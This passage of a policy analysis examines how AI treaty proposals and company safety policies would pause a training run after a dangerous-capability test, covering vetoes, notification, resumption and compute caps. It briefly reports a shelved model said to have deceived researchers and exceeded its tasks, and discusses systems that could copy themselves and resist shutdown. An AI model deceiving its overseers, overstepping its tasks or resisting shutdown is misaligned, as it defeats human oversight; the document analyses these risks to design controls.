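These restrictions would matter even more under a treaty. An engineer who has noticed a dangerous ability may be the quickest source of a warning, but could be discouraged from speaking if the company must know about the conversation. Apollo's team also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Inspectors could accept limits on publication, since they need to report only to the treaty body, but a developer should not be able to delay or edit that report.

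### The incentive not to test

A developer that expects a positive result to end its project has a reason to avoid the test. Competition gives it another, because a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Without openly refusing, the developer can schedule the test late, give the model too little time, or skip the fine-tuning that would reveal what the model can do.

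Penalties for undetected capabilities could in principle correct this, but they might have to be very large. In the earlier example of 200 runs, testing gives each run a 5.75 per cent chance of an alarm (11.5 in 200). It also reduces the chance of an undetected crossing from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Suppose that every alarm ends the project and that the authorities later discover half of all undetected crossings. For a developer that cares only about money, testing pays if

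0.5 × 0.8% × penalty > 5.75% × value of the project

The penalty would have to exceed 14 times the value of the project. If a false alarm led only to a pause that cost 5 per cent of the project's value, and only real crossings ended the project, a penalty of a little under three times its value would be enough. Developers would therefore have much less to fear from testing if an alarm led to a pause and a second test. A heavy penalty also gives developers a strong reason to hide a crossing they discover late, so the law should treat prompt disclosure far more leniently than concealment.

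Mandatory tests at fixed amounts of compute would remove the choice of whether to test. METR's template goes further by requiring a developer to write a safety case before scaling up a leading model. The safety case must show that the next stage of training will not cross a hazardous threshold without the necessary protections, and a third party must approve it. The developer must stop before training goes beyond what the approved safety case allows. A treaty could apply the same rule to each stage of a licensed run, so that a developer that didn't test would have no permission to continue.

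The developer would still gain from a weak test, so someone other than the developer should choose and pay outside evaluators, who should choose the tasks and do the elicitation themselves. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company. A treaty body could also pay a bounty to any evaluator who elicits a dangerous ability that earlier testers missed, and protect employees who report that their company held back a model's performance. Bounties would encourage doubtful alarms, so the body should pay only after a second team reproduces the result.

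## What must stop after a crossing, and when may training resume?

No published treaty proposal contains a complete procedure for the days after a crossing. Most give someone the power or the duty to stop the run, but none sets a deadline in hours or days, and their tests for resuming training are vague or missing. They also concentrate on training, although the checkpoint that triggered the halt already has the dangerous ability and stopping the run does not prevent anyone from using that checkpoint.

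### The pause in the MIRI draft

In the example, a developer has approval for 5×10^23 FLOP. On the seventh day, at 3×10^23 FLOP, a test shows that a checkpoint can automate AI research. Under the MIRI draft, the halt would take four steps.

1. The CTB asks for the checkpoint, which the developer's government must provide. CTB officials test it at their own facility or on monitored chips.
2. If the CTB finds the results "worrisome", it may order a pause of this run or of a whole class of runs.
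3. The developer stops training.
4. The pause lasts until the CTB "deems it safe" for training to proceed.

The draft sets no time limit for any of these steps. On 1,000 chips, the run uses about 4.3×10^22 FLOP a day, a little over a fifth of what remains in its budget. If the CTB took three days to decide, the developer would have used nearly two-thirds of the remainder. If it took five days, the run would use up its budget before any pause.

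Other parts of the draft do have short deadlines. A government that receives a complaint from another member must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten and digital developments spread faster, and they add that even five may be too long. Five days is certainly too long here, since the run would end before the explanation arrived. A pause order for a twelve-day run has to take effect within hours, so in practice the run stops when the test comes back positive and the CTB reviews the decision afterwards.

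The CTB also has to learn of the result. No clause would oblige the developer's staff to report the ability if they found it first. An employee could still report it, because the draft protects people who disclose activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if nobody has broken the agreement. The draft also voids any contract that forbids such disclosures. Once the CTB has the result, it must share it with the United States and China. Other members have no right to be told, but the Director-General may inform them or the public to reduce the chance of extinction.

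The rule is stricter above the cap. Whatever the model's abilities, a government that discovers a run over the limit must report it to the CTB and halt it, and the run may resume only with the CTB's approval. A government that found an unauthorised weather model in training at 1.1×10^24 FLOP would have to stop it immediately. If it found the checkpoint in the example, it could wait for the CTB to act, unless the disputed general duty in Article I already required it to step in. Requiring governments to report capability findings and halt those runs too would remove this inconsistency.

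The power to pause a whole class of runs is useful because a crossing often reveals something about a method. Suppose the developer reached the ability through an unusually good data preparation method. Other licensed developers using the same method might be only days behind. The CTB could pause them all, and it could remove the method from its list of approved techniques so that no new run above 10^22 FLOP could use it. But an order has to describe the class, and a description precise enough to follow would reveal to every recipient which method works. The CTB could hide the method by pausing, say, every language model run above 10^23 FLOP, but that would also stop many unrelated projects.

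### Small runs during a pause

It is unclear how far the CTB's power to pause training extends below 10^22 FLOP, and this matters most for the paused model itself. The developer's 1,000 chips could fine-tune the checkpoint with 5×10^21 FLOP in under three hours. If the order covered only the original run, this fine-tuning would still be lawful, even though good post-training can improve a model far more than the five cancelled days of training would have.

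The narrower reading of that power, which excludes small runs, seems better because the MIRI draft exempts those runs from oversight, and a pause order is plainly a form of that oversight. This reading also matches what the CTB could do in practice, since it may not know who owns an undeclared cluster of 16 chips. At the speed assumed for the example run, such a cluster could complete the same fine-tuning in about a week.

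The draft's research rules can also apply to small runs, because they set no minimum FLOP. They cover improvements in training methods that would significantly raise a general model's capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs. If the CTB's research division classified the work as banned, governments would have to stop it and punish anyone who continued. Each government must also set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. These channels are the closest the draft comes to a containment procedure, but they cover knowledge of methods, so a developer that had used only approved methods and produced a surprisingly capable model might have no discovery to report.

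A pause order could avoid this difficulty entirely by covering all further training of the named model and its copies, no matter how much compute the training uses.

### How other proposals would halt the run

Miotti's draft puts more weight on preparation. Every government must write at least one emergency response plan and test it regularly to show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development or stop a dangerous model from spreading. Examples in the text include stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the compute cap, and withdrawing access through a model's API, the interface that lets outside software use it. The draft also creates a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for developers.

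In the example, the developer would have to report the ability through that channel on the seventh day, without being asked. The government would activate its plan, warn other governments and report a suspected highly dangerous system to the UN Security Council. This handles a developer's own discovery much better than the MIRI draft does. Regular drills would also help, because they might reveal that the official who can stop a run has no way to reach the data centre at a weekend. But a government that rehearsed only the compute example would practise reading a FLOP count, which is much easier than deciding what to do about a disputed test result.

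Miotti provides no test for resuming an individual run. A future international agency could lift the compute cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The separate ban on highly dangerous systems has no condition for lifting it, so a model covered by it would stay illegal until the parties changed the treaty.

Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the government must pause a model's development if the AI safety institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk. "Development" is broader than "training run" and would plausibly include fine-tuning the checkpoint or building tools that let it work by itself. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could enforce the pause by cutting off access. The treaty does not expressly require the government to tell other governments about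 the finding, and it sets no time limit and no test for resuming. Presumably the institutes would have to withdraw their finding after a new audit before development could resume.

A different proposal sets two compute limits. Inspectors must watch any run above the Frontier threshold, and runs above the higher Horizon threshold are forbidden by default. An inspector who finds signs that the precautions are too weak for what the model can now do may pause the run immediately, and the developer may appeal to continue. This could be the fastest halt, because the person who sees the test result can stop the run. If the example run were above the Frontier threshold, it could stop on the seventh day.

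That trigger depends on the precautions as well as the model, so the developer might win its appeal by improving security. This makes sense if the main worry is an accident or theft during training, but less so if the treaty aims to prevent the capability from existing. Many of the safety standards that inspectors would use to judge the precautions have also not been written yet. Below the Frontier threshold, testing could wait until training ends, as long as the model's output had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

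In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which other developers also pause when one reports a crossing. Scholefield and colleagues include it among the schemes that use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether development may continue. Coordinated pausing keeps a developer that reports a crossing from losing ground to its rivals while it waits. Without it, a competitor in the example that kept training for those five days might reach the same ability and face no halt. But competitors also learn from the warning that the ability is within reach. A developer might also exaggerate a finding to hold up a rival about to overtake it, so someone independent would need to confirm the result before a general pause lasted long.

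| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Time limit | Duty to notify | Test for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, run below the cap | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, if the CTB acts | One run or a class of runs | None | CTB informs the US and China; developer has no duty to report a finding | CTB considers it safe |
| MIRI draft, run above the cap | Discovery of the run | The run | None | Government informs the CTB | CTB approval |
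| Miotti | Dangerous AI development | Training or access to the model | "Swiftly" | Developers and governments report dangerous capabilities | None for a single run |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Institutes find unacceptable risk | Development of the model | None | None stated | None |
| Frontier and Horizon thresholds | Danger exceeds the precautions in place | The run | None | None stated | Successful appeal |

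### What could justify resuming

Resuming is straightforward if the alarm was false. Inspectors run a stronger second test, find that the model lacks the prohibited capability, and let the developer restart from the saved checkpoint, with a few days lost.

It is hard to say what evidence would be enough to resume training after a real crossing. The MIRI draft gives no criteria for the phrase "deems it safe". Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions as a whole, including several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They expect meeting such conditions could take decades. If the CTB applied the same standard to one run, a pause after a real crossing would in effect be a permanent ban. That would fit the treaty's purpose, but the text should then call it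 a ban, so that developers know this risk when they take a licence.

A developer might offer to change the run instead, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and removing data about AI research. The MIRI draft lets the CTB approve a set of small modifications in advance, but a change like this would presumably need fresh approval. The change might also fail, because a model that gained the ability through general improvement in reasoning and coding would probably acquire it again. Inspectors could reasonably allow such a restart only with much more frequent tests.

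Better safeguards are another possible ground for resuming training, though a stronger one for some abilities than for others. Security against theft and limits on what users can ask both reduce the danger from a model that can help a stranger build a weapon. But they don't stop a developer from using its own model to automate AI research, and the developer is the most likely user of that ability.

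Scholefield and colleagues also contrast two views on who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to supply evidence of safety. Righetti suggests working backwards from a test that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training can make a bioweapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would ideally ask developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet and that developers may have to provide broader risk assessments instead.

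The two approaches suit different stages of a halt. A controlled trial could take months, which is too long to require before pausing a twelve-day run, but it could be required before training resumes. Once a credible test has found the ability, a developer that wants to continue despite this evidence of danger should have to produce the stronger evidence.

A safety case would be the natural form for that evidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers expect early safety cases to rely on tests showing that a system lacks a dangerous capability, while mathematical models and formal proofs may come later. A developer whose model has just shown the capability cannot make this simplest kind of safety case, and would need a kind of argument that researchers have yet to develop.

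If a pause lapsed after 30 days, a developer could wait for the CTB to fail to agree, but if it never lapsed, the CTB could leave a harmless project stopped without giving a reason. A sensible rule would keep training stopped until the CTB decides, but require a reasoned decision by a fixed date and allow the developer to appeal. Idle chips would cost about $29,000 a day, so twelve days would cost as much as the whole run. The developer can avoid most of this expense by saving the state of the run and using the chips for other permitted work, but saving the run means keeping the dangerous checkpoint.

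### The checkpoint already exists

Deleting the checkpoint would not clear a government of suspicion, because nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof training logs would not be enough. Someone could extract the parameters through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical traces of a chip's activity, such as its power use. The developer is best placed to do this because it controls the hardware.

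Barnett concludes that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's inference and ongoing surveillance in case the parameters are moved off-site. Even that may come too late, because a copy could have been moved before the surveillance began. Inspectors could monitor inference by looking for prohibited work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only models on an approved list. The approved list seems more promising for the example, because a request to speed up a training program looks much like ordinary programming.

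Either method would have to reach very small installations. The model in the example has 40 billion parameters. At two bytes each, it takes up 80 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Training used 1,000 chips, but two H100 chips, with 160 gigabytes of memory between them, are enough to run the model. A 16-chip cluster, which the MIRI draft would not require anyone to declare, could run eight copies, each handling many tasks at once. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

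Some of the tools that enforce a training ban would not prevent use of the existing checkpoint. For example, the MIRI draft allows for restricting the bandwidth between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. That would stop the run but leave the checkpoint usable. Switching the chips off stops both training and inference, and the draft requires it wherever the CTB cannot verify what the hardware is doing. Barnett treats a general shutdown as a last resort because it would also end the ordinary, beneficial use of AI. Switching off one developer's 1,000 chips would interrupt little of that use, but it would not affect a copy of the checkpoint already held elsewhere.

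Barnett's argument concerns trained models, but it largely applies to the example checkpoint too. The checkpoint has had only 60 per cent of its planned training, though the remaining training has no bearing on what it can already do. The test found the ability after whatever fine-tuning and tools the testers added, so a usable version already exists on their machines. Anyone with the raw checkpoint could try to repeat that work, and Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that somebody could modify into a harmful form. The argument would be weaker if the test had found only an early sign of the ability, or if the model needed so much computation at inference that a thief would need a large cluster to use it.

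Copies of an unfinished model in a licensed run are easier to track than in the cases that worry Barnett most. No customer has used the model, few employees can copy it, and it sits in a declared facility that American and Chinese inspectors could enter before the crossing. Both governments may therefore have their own records of what left the building. Those records could not rule out a hidden copy, but they would give a rival better evidence than the developer's word. This advantage disappears quickly if the halt is slow or the developer shares the checkpoint with a partner for testing.

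An order that sealed only the flagged checkpoint would also leave the developer with the material needed to make another. Suppose the developer still had the checkpoint from 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which passed its test. Training forward from there would recreate the dangerous model in about three and a half days, compared with seven from the code and data alone. The MIRI draft spreads some of this material further, because the CTB must see all the code and data before the run and must share whatever information it receives with the United States and China. The draft protects the data against copying and generally bars governments from models they did not train, but it should also specify whether the duty to share includes the information needed to recreate a model that has crossed a tripwire.

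If the checkpoint can act without supervision, inspectors should first disconnect it from outside networks. Barnett considers future systems that could copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. He cites a RAND report that explores responses as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but doubts that even these would be sure to work. Nothing in the example shows that the checkpoint has this ability, but isolating it for a day would do almost no harm.

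### Pauses that companies have promised

Company policies contain the most detailed pause commitments now in use, but they leave the decision to the company. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it surveyed, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment. Such conditions would not affect the example run, because the developer has not tried to release anything.

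The eight commitments to halt development also cover different dangers. According to METR's comparison, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft address automated AI research. Meta's and G42's policies do not. Both cover biological threats and hacking, and Meta's also covers chemical weapons. NVIDIA's list of risks also omits AI research. Meta's commitment to "stop development" at its critical risk threshold would therefore not apply to a checkpoint whose only dangerous ability was AI research.

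Unlike a treaty tripwire, these commitments generally let training continue after a crossing if suitable safeguards are ready, and require the company to halt if they are not. Meta would stop if it could not mitigate the risk. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with "High" capability needs security controls during development and further safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The commitments therefore include a test for resuming training, which most of the treaty drafts lack, but each company decides for itself whether it has passed.

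A company can also rewrite the promise. All twelve policies in METR's survey allowed for updates, and some may have changed since. California's SB 53 makes the commitments somewhat firmer by requiring a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, including any pause condition. But the law does not cover a run as small as the one in the example.

A company may give up a planned launch for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a system behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that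 the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This was a voluntary decision about release, which does not oblige a company to stop training the model, delete it or stop using it internally. The reason also differed from the one in the example. Deception would not trigger a tripwire based only on capability, and a model could pass every alignment test and still be able to automate AI research. The MIRI draft's clause on "capabilities or behaviors" is wide enough to cover both problems.

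The case is better evidence that a company will delay a product than that it will abandon a line of research. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI could decide for itself that the later model was good enough, whereas under a treaty halt someone else would have to agree.

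## Who can order the halt, and who can block or end it?

Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) can order a licensed run to pause, but the United States or China, acting alone, can apparently cancel the order. Both sit on the Executive Council, whose members can each veto the CTB's decisions. If one of them hosts the run, it can therefore restart its own developer's training. The draft is much stricter before training begins, when either country can prevent a run by refusing to sign.

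### The veto before and after training starts

Suppose the developer in the example trains its model in the United States. The American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run before it can start. They represent their governments, not the CTB, so the United States cannot use its veto over CTB decisions to override a refusal by the Chinese inspector.

On the seventh day, a test shows that the checkpoint can automate AI research, and the CTB orders a pause. Article III gives each Council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB", which include pause orders. Scher and colleagues confirm in their notes that the CTB can act quickly but that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If the United States vetoes the order, the run can continue to 5×10^23 FLOP, even if China supports the pause.

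The stronger reading is that pause orders can be vetoed. The veto in Article III has no exceptions and even covers powers that the Council delegates to the CTB. MIRI's May 2026 summary also repeats the rule without an exception. A lawyer for the CTB could still argue that the drafters may have meant pause orders to be immune, because Article IV expressly mentions the veto where it lets the CTB exempt safe projects from the cap, but not where it creates the power to pause. The lawyer could add that a pause lasts until the CTB itself considers training safe.

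The draft doesn't specify when a member must use its veto, whether it must give reasons, or whether the pause stays in force while it decides. Emergency changes to the compute thresholds stay in force for thirty days, but the draft has no similar rule for pause orders.

The veto could also work against the host. If Washington accepted the pause and the CTB later cleared the run, Beijing could veto the clearance and keep the run stopped. Washington might then try, weeks late, to veto the original order, and the text has no rule for deciding whose veto would count.

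A host country outside the Council cannot veto a pause. Canada, for example, could not lift a pause on a Canadian training run, but the United States or China could. The Council may admit more members, and each new member would gain the power to cancel a pause.

Deadlock is safer when a run is above the cap, because the host must halt the run automatically and either Council member can veto the CTB's approval to resume it. If the two governments disagree, the weather model in the earlier comparison stays off, while the automated AI researcher keeps training.

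### What else could stop the run

The Chinese inspector might instead try to withdraw approval, as authorities in many licensing systems can when the facts change. But Article IV requires the inspectors' approval before training starts and gives the CTB the power to stop a run under way. This division suggests that inspectors have no further power over a run once they have approved it, at least until the developer wants to change it by more than the small modifications the CTB has approved in advance.

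Inspectors could avoid the problem by signing a narrower approval. Either inspector may require modifications before the run starts, and could insist that the approval expire if a checkpoint reaches a named test result. They could also approve one stage at a time, such as up to the next doubling of compute. Further training would then need two new signatures, and Washington would have no CTB decision to veto. This is the best fix without an amendment, which would need the Council's consensus, but it works only if an inspector remembers to ask for it on every run.

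The rest of the draft offers Beijing much less. Washington could not hide the test result, because the CTB shares its information with both governments. But Article X requires the Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If Beijing suspected that the developer had moved the checkpoint to an undeclared building, Washington could block the visit. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under Article IX of that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

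China could also file a complaint against the United States under Article XI, but the Executive Council would judge it, and the United States would take part in that decision. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but doesn't define the word. An order to accept more monitoring or give up hardware would almost certainly count as proactive, so the United States could block it.

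Article XII lets a single government take "Protective Actions" without the Council if it has credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, though outside emergencies the government should try measures such as sanctions first. Beijing would struggle to show a breach, because the run has valid approval, remains under the cap and continues only because Washington used a veto that the treaty grants. It would have to rely on the disputed general duty in Article I. The Council would review any strike afterwards, but Beijing could presumably use the same consensus rule to block a finding against itself.

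Scher and colleagues mention two technical devices that would change this balance, though they suggest them as barriers to leaving the treaty and include neither in the draft. Kill switches inside large chip clusters would let either government permanently shut off the other's hardware. Locks on new chips would disable them unless several governments kept renewing their permission. Beijing could then stop the run by not renewing its permission, although this would probably also stop unrelated work on the same chips.

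### Three disputes over the same run

The other proposals lead to different results when the people in charge disagree. To compare them, assume that the run is large enough for each set of rules to apply. This means that the safety institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty have set their threshold at 10^23 FLOP or lower, and that the run is above the lower limit in the Frontier and Horizon proposal.

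If the host government denies the test result, it can veto the pause under the MIRI draft and let training continue. In ControlAI's system, a national regulator and its AI Safety Board decide. A truly independent regulator could stop the run against its own government's wishes. Otherwise, training would continue, because ControlAI's brief gives other countries no part in the decision.

Scholefield and colleagues rely on a network of national safety institutes, but the host country's institute would probably do the testing. They cite researchers who think institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so the other institutes would have to accept the host institute's results. Their treaty has no rule for settling the disagreement if a foreign institute objected. Even if the institutes' finding were unanimous, the host government would be responsible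 for enforcing the pause against its own developer.

Under the Frontier and Horizon proposal, an inspector could stop the run at once, and the developer would have to appeal. But the inspectors may be national or international, and if the host government employed them, it could tell them not to act.

The two governments might instead accept the result and want to continue anyway, perhaps because they plan to share the automated researcher. Under the MIRI draft, either could veto the pause, and together they could dismiss the Director-General who ordered it. The Director-General could still use the power to inform the public. The governments could try to veto that decision too, but a veto couldn't undo the disclosure once people had read the results.

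An independent regulator or an international inspector could also order a halt that both governments opposed. However, two determined governments could change the law or refuse to enforce the order, and no decision rule can prevent this if the treaty depends on them. A rule can still make the breach slower and more public, which gives legislators, employees and other countries time to object.

Suppose three of the CTB's five evaluators believe the result and two think the test was flawed. The MIRI draft has no voting rule for the CTB, so the decision presumably falls to the Director-General. The pause clause requires only that monitoring "indicates" a worrisome capability, which would justify acting on the view of three evaluators, or even two, but the Director-General may also wait.

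ControlAI's board would take advice from a Scientific Advisory Group. ControlAI would also prohibit any system without a safety case, so a developer that could not answer the evaluators' doubts would have to stop. Scholefield and colleagues require a pause only after the institutes have found an unacceptable risk, and a divided group may never reach that finding. Under the Frontier and Horizon proposal, one inspector with evidence of danger is enough for a halt, and the sceptics' view would matter on appeal.

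| Rules | Host government denies the result | Both governments want to continue | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Continues if the host is on the Council and vetoes the pause | Continues after either veto | Director-General presumably decides |
| ControlAI | Stops only if the regulator is independent | Stops until the governments change the law or ignore the regulator | Stops unless the developer has a safety case |
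| Scholefield and colleagues | Continues unless the institutes find unacceptable risk and the host enforces the pause | Continues in practice | Probably continues |
| Frontier and Horizon | Stops pending appeal, unless the host controls the inspectors | Stops pending appeal if the inspectors are international and the host obeys | Stops pending appeal |

### Choosing who decides

On-site inspectors can decide fastest, since the CTB would first have to obtain the checkpoint and test it. A national regulator may have to give the developer notice and a hearing, and a network of institutes would be slower still if several had to agree.

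The safety institutes have the most relevant experience. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recruiting would be harder under the Frontier and Horizon proposal, because inspectors should know frontier AI but have no past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. Few of them could inspect a major developer without having worked for it.

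None of these bodies is fully independent of governments. The CTB's Director-General serves a four-year term that the Council can renew once or cut short, and Council members fund the CTB's regular budget. Safety institutes are usually government bodies. The conflict-of-interest rule for Frontier and Horizon inspectors covers their ties to the company they inspect, but not their ties to the state that employs them.

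A national regulator has the strongest legal authority at home, since a legislature creates it and courts can review its decisions. But other countries have little reason to trust its judgement about a domestic company. The CTB has better standing abroad, although only the United States and China would have a vote at first. A network of institutes could include more countries, but many countries have no institute. Scholefield and colleagues found in 2025 that China had no official national institute, although five institutions there had similar functions.

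A treaty could combine these strengths by making it easier to stop a run than to restart it. Either country's inspector could halt training immediately. The CTB and outside institutes would then retest the checkpoint, and training would resume only if both governments agreed, so neither could restart its own developer's run alone. A mistaken halt would have a modest cost. At the prices used earlier, the developer in the example has spent about $210,000 on computation by the seventh day, and even a run at the cap would cost about $700,000.

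A government might order halts to delay its rival's companies, whose commercial losses could far exceed the price of the chips. But either government can already block a run before it starts, so the power to halt one would extend a power they already have. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and a similar quota could limit halts that the host government opposes. Governments would have to save their last few halts for serious cases, and one that had used its quota would need the CTB's support to order another.

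### Independent regulators and China

ControlAI's system depends on regulators that can resist political pressure. This is a serious problem in China, where regulators work under Communist Party leadership and powerful ministries or favoured companies can influence them. A regulator might accept a weak test or an incomplete report without openly abandoning the treaty, and several such concessions could let a dangerous run finish.

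Experience in other industries supports this concern. China tried to create a more independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s, but the regulator struggled against stronger state bodies. In November 2020, authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. That case shows how closely regulation can follow political priorities. It also shows that China can halt a powerful company very quickly when its leaders want to.

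Local officials may have different priorities from the central government. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brings jobs and prestige to a province could receive similar protection.

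One reply is that foreign governments need reliable evidence more than they need an independent Chinese regulator. China's nuclear regulators are also part of a Party-led system, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities alongside them. A treaty could require technical competence, open records and international inspectors instead of political independence. This would help reveal when a training run had reached a prohibited capability, but inspectors who can only report it would still depend on Beijing to stop the run.

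Others suggest relying on central government inspectors, or even on the Party committees inside technology companies, to overcome local resistance. That works only while the country's leaders want to comply. If they have decided to keep the model, stronger central control helps them do so.

American agencies also face pressure from elected officials and large companies, and a president who saw an automated AI researcher as a national advantage might want the run to continue. A halt that depended on the host's regulator would be unreliable in either country, which is a good reason to give the other side's inspector the power to stop a run.

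### Appeals, compensation and secret evidence

The MIRI draft gives a developer no right of appeal. Only governments can use its dispute procedure, so an American or Chinese company would ask its own government to veto the pause. That could be quick, but it would favour companies with political influence over those with good evidence. The ControlAI brief and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose do not mention appeals. The Frontier and Horizon proposal provides for an appeal but does not specify who would hear it, how long it could take or what the developer would have to prove.

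A technical panel with members from outside the United States and China would be better placed to judge a disputed test. It could order new experiments and publish its reasons while the run stayed stopped. If the panel only advised the two governments, each would keep its power to prevent a restart, but a government that rejected a clear finding would have to explain why.

None of the four proposals provides compensation for a licensee that followed every rule. The nearest provision in the MIRI draft is a note, in connection with moving chips into monitored facilities, that the US government may take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. A licensee would have a much weaker claim to compensation for a temporary pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building did not automatically count as a taking of property,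 and a pause in training might last only days.

Compensation for false alarms would still be good policy, because it would give developers less reason to resist tests and governments less reason to veto pauses. A fee of $10,000 on each of the 200 licensed runs considered earlier would cover the roughly $2 million that false alarms cost. The fee is about 3 per cent of the cost of the run in the example. The fund should pay for idle chips and staff, but not for the developer's expected profits. After a real crossing, it could refund some of the cost of the computation if the developer had reported the result promptly. It should not pay for the lost value of the model, because that would reward the developer for creating something the treaty prohibits.

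Some of the evidence behind a halt may have to stay secret. A developer that learned the test questions could train its next model to pass them, and an employee who reported the prohibited capability might need anonymity. Under the MIRI draft, governments outside the Council may receive only a summary of the test results, and the developer has no right to see the results.

A developer cannot respond to a finding without knowing what its model did. The CTB could disclose the score and describe the ability, then let an expert with security clearance examine the full test on the developer's behalf. The second test should use new questions, so that disclosing parts of the old one does little harm. Evidence from spies or informants is harder to share, but it should rarely be decisive, because the CTB can obtain the checkpoint and test it.

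### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to continue their AI dialogue and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but none of their published commitments gives anyone authority to halt a training run. They had held their first AI dialogue shortly before the summit, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

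The two governments described this agreement in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The main difference is that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. A treaty would need a more careful definition, because a ban on "super intelligence" would cover ordinary chatbots if the term meant all AI. The MIRI draft uses the term only for systems that could destroy humanity.

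It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to disclose, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In the example, American officials could use the channel to warn Beijing about the checkpoint, but no published rule would require them to, and Beijing could reply only with a request to stop.

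President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not affect a civilian training run.

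Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting also left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Those disputes matter for a halt because the MIRI draft would require both countries to declare their large chip clusters and admit each other's inspectors. Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. Secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs come in the second stage, and binding limits on training take effect only in the fourth. The autumn talks produced an agreement on a channel, but no public commitment to give notice of training runs.

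## Can the compute cap be lowered fast enough, and how far?

A treaty body could lower the cap within days of a training run reaching a prohibited capability, but under the MIRI draft the United States or China could let the cut expire a month later. A lower cap is also harder to enforce. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could complete a prohibited run in 73 days if the cap were 10^23 FLOP, and in about a week if it were 10^22.

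The model in the example showed no sign of the dangerous ability at 1.5×10^23 FLOP but could automate AI research at 3×10^23. Any developer who uses the same methods and data can expect a similar result, so a cap of 10^24 is too high for all of them. A pause order can temporarily hold back those runs. A new cap should be no higher than 1.5×10^23, and it would have to keep falling as methods improve.

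### How long a revision takes

Under Miotti's draft treaty, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap and discuss changes to the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, where regulation begins. The draft includes no voting rule for these meetings. An international agency would later adjust both the cap and the threshold, once governments had negotiated its creation.

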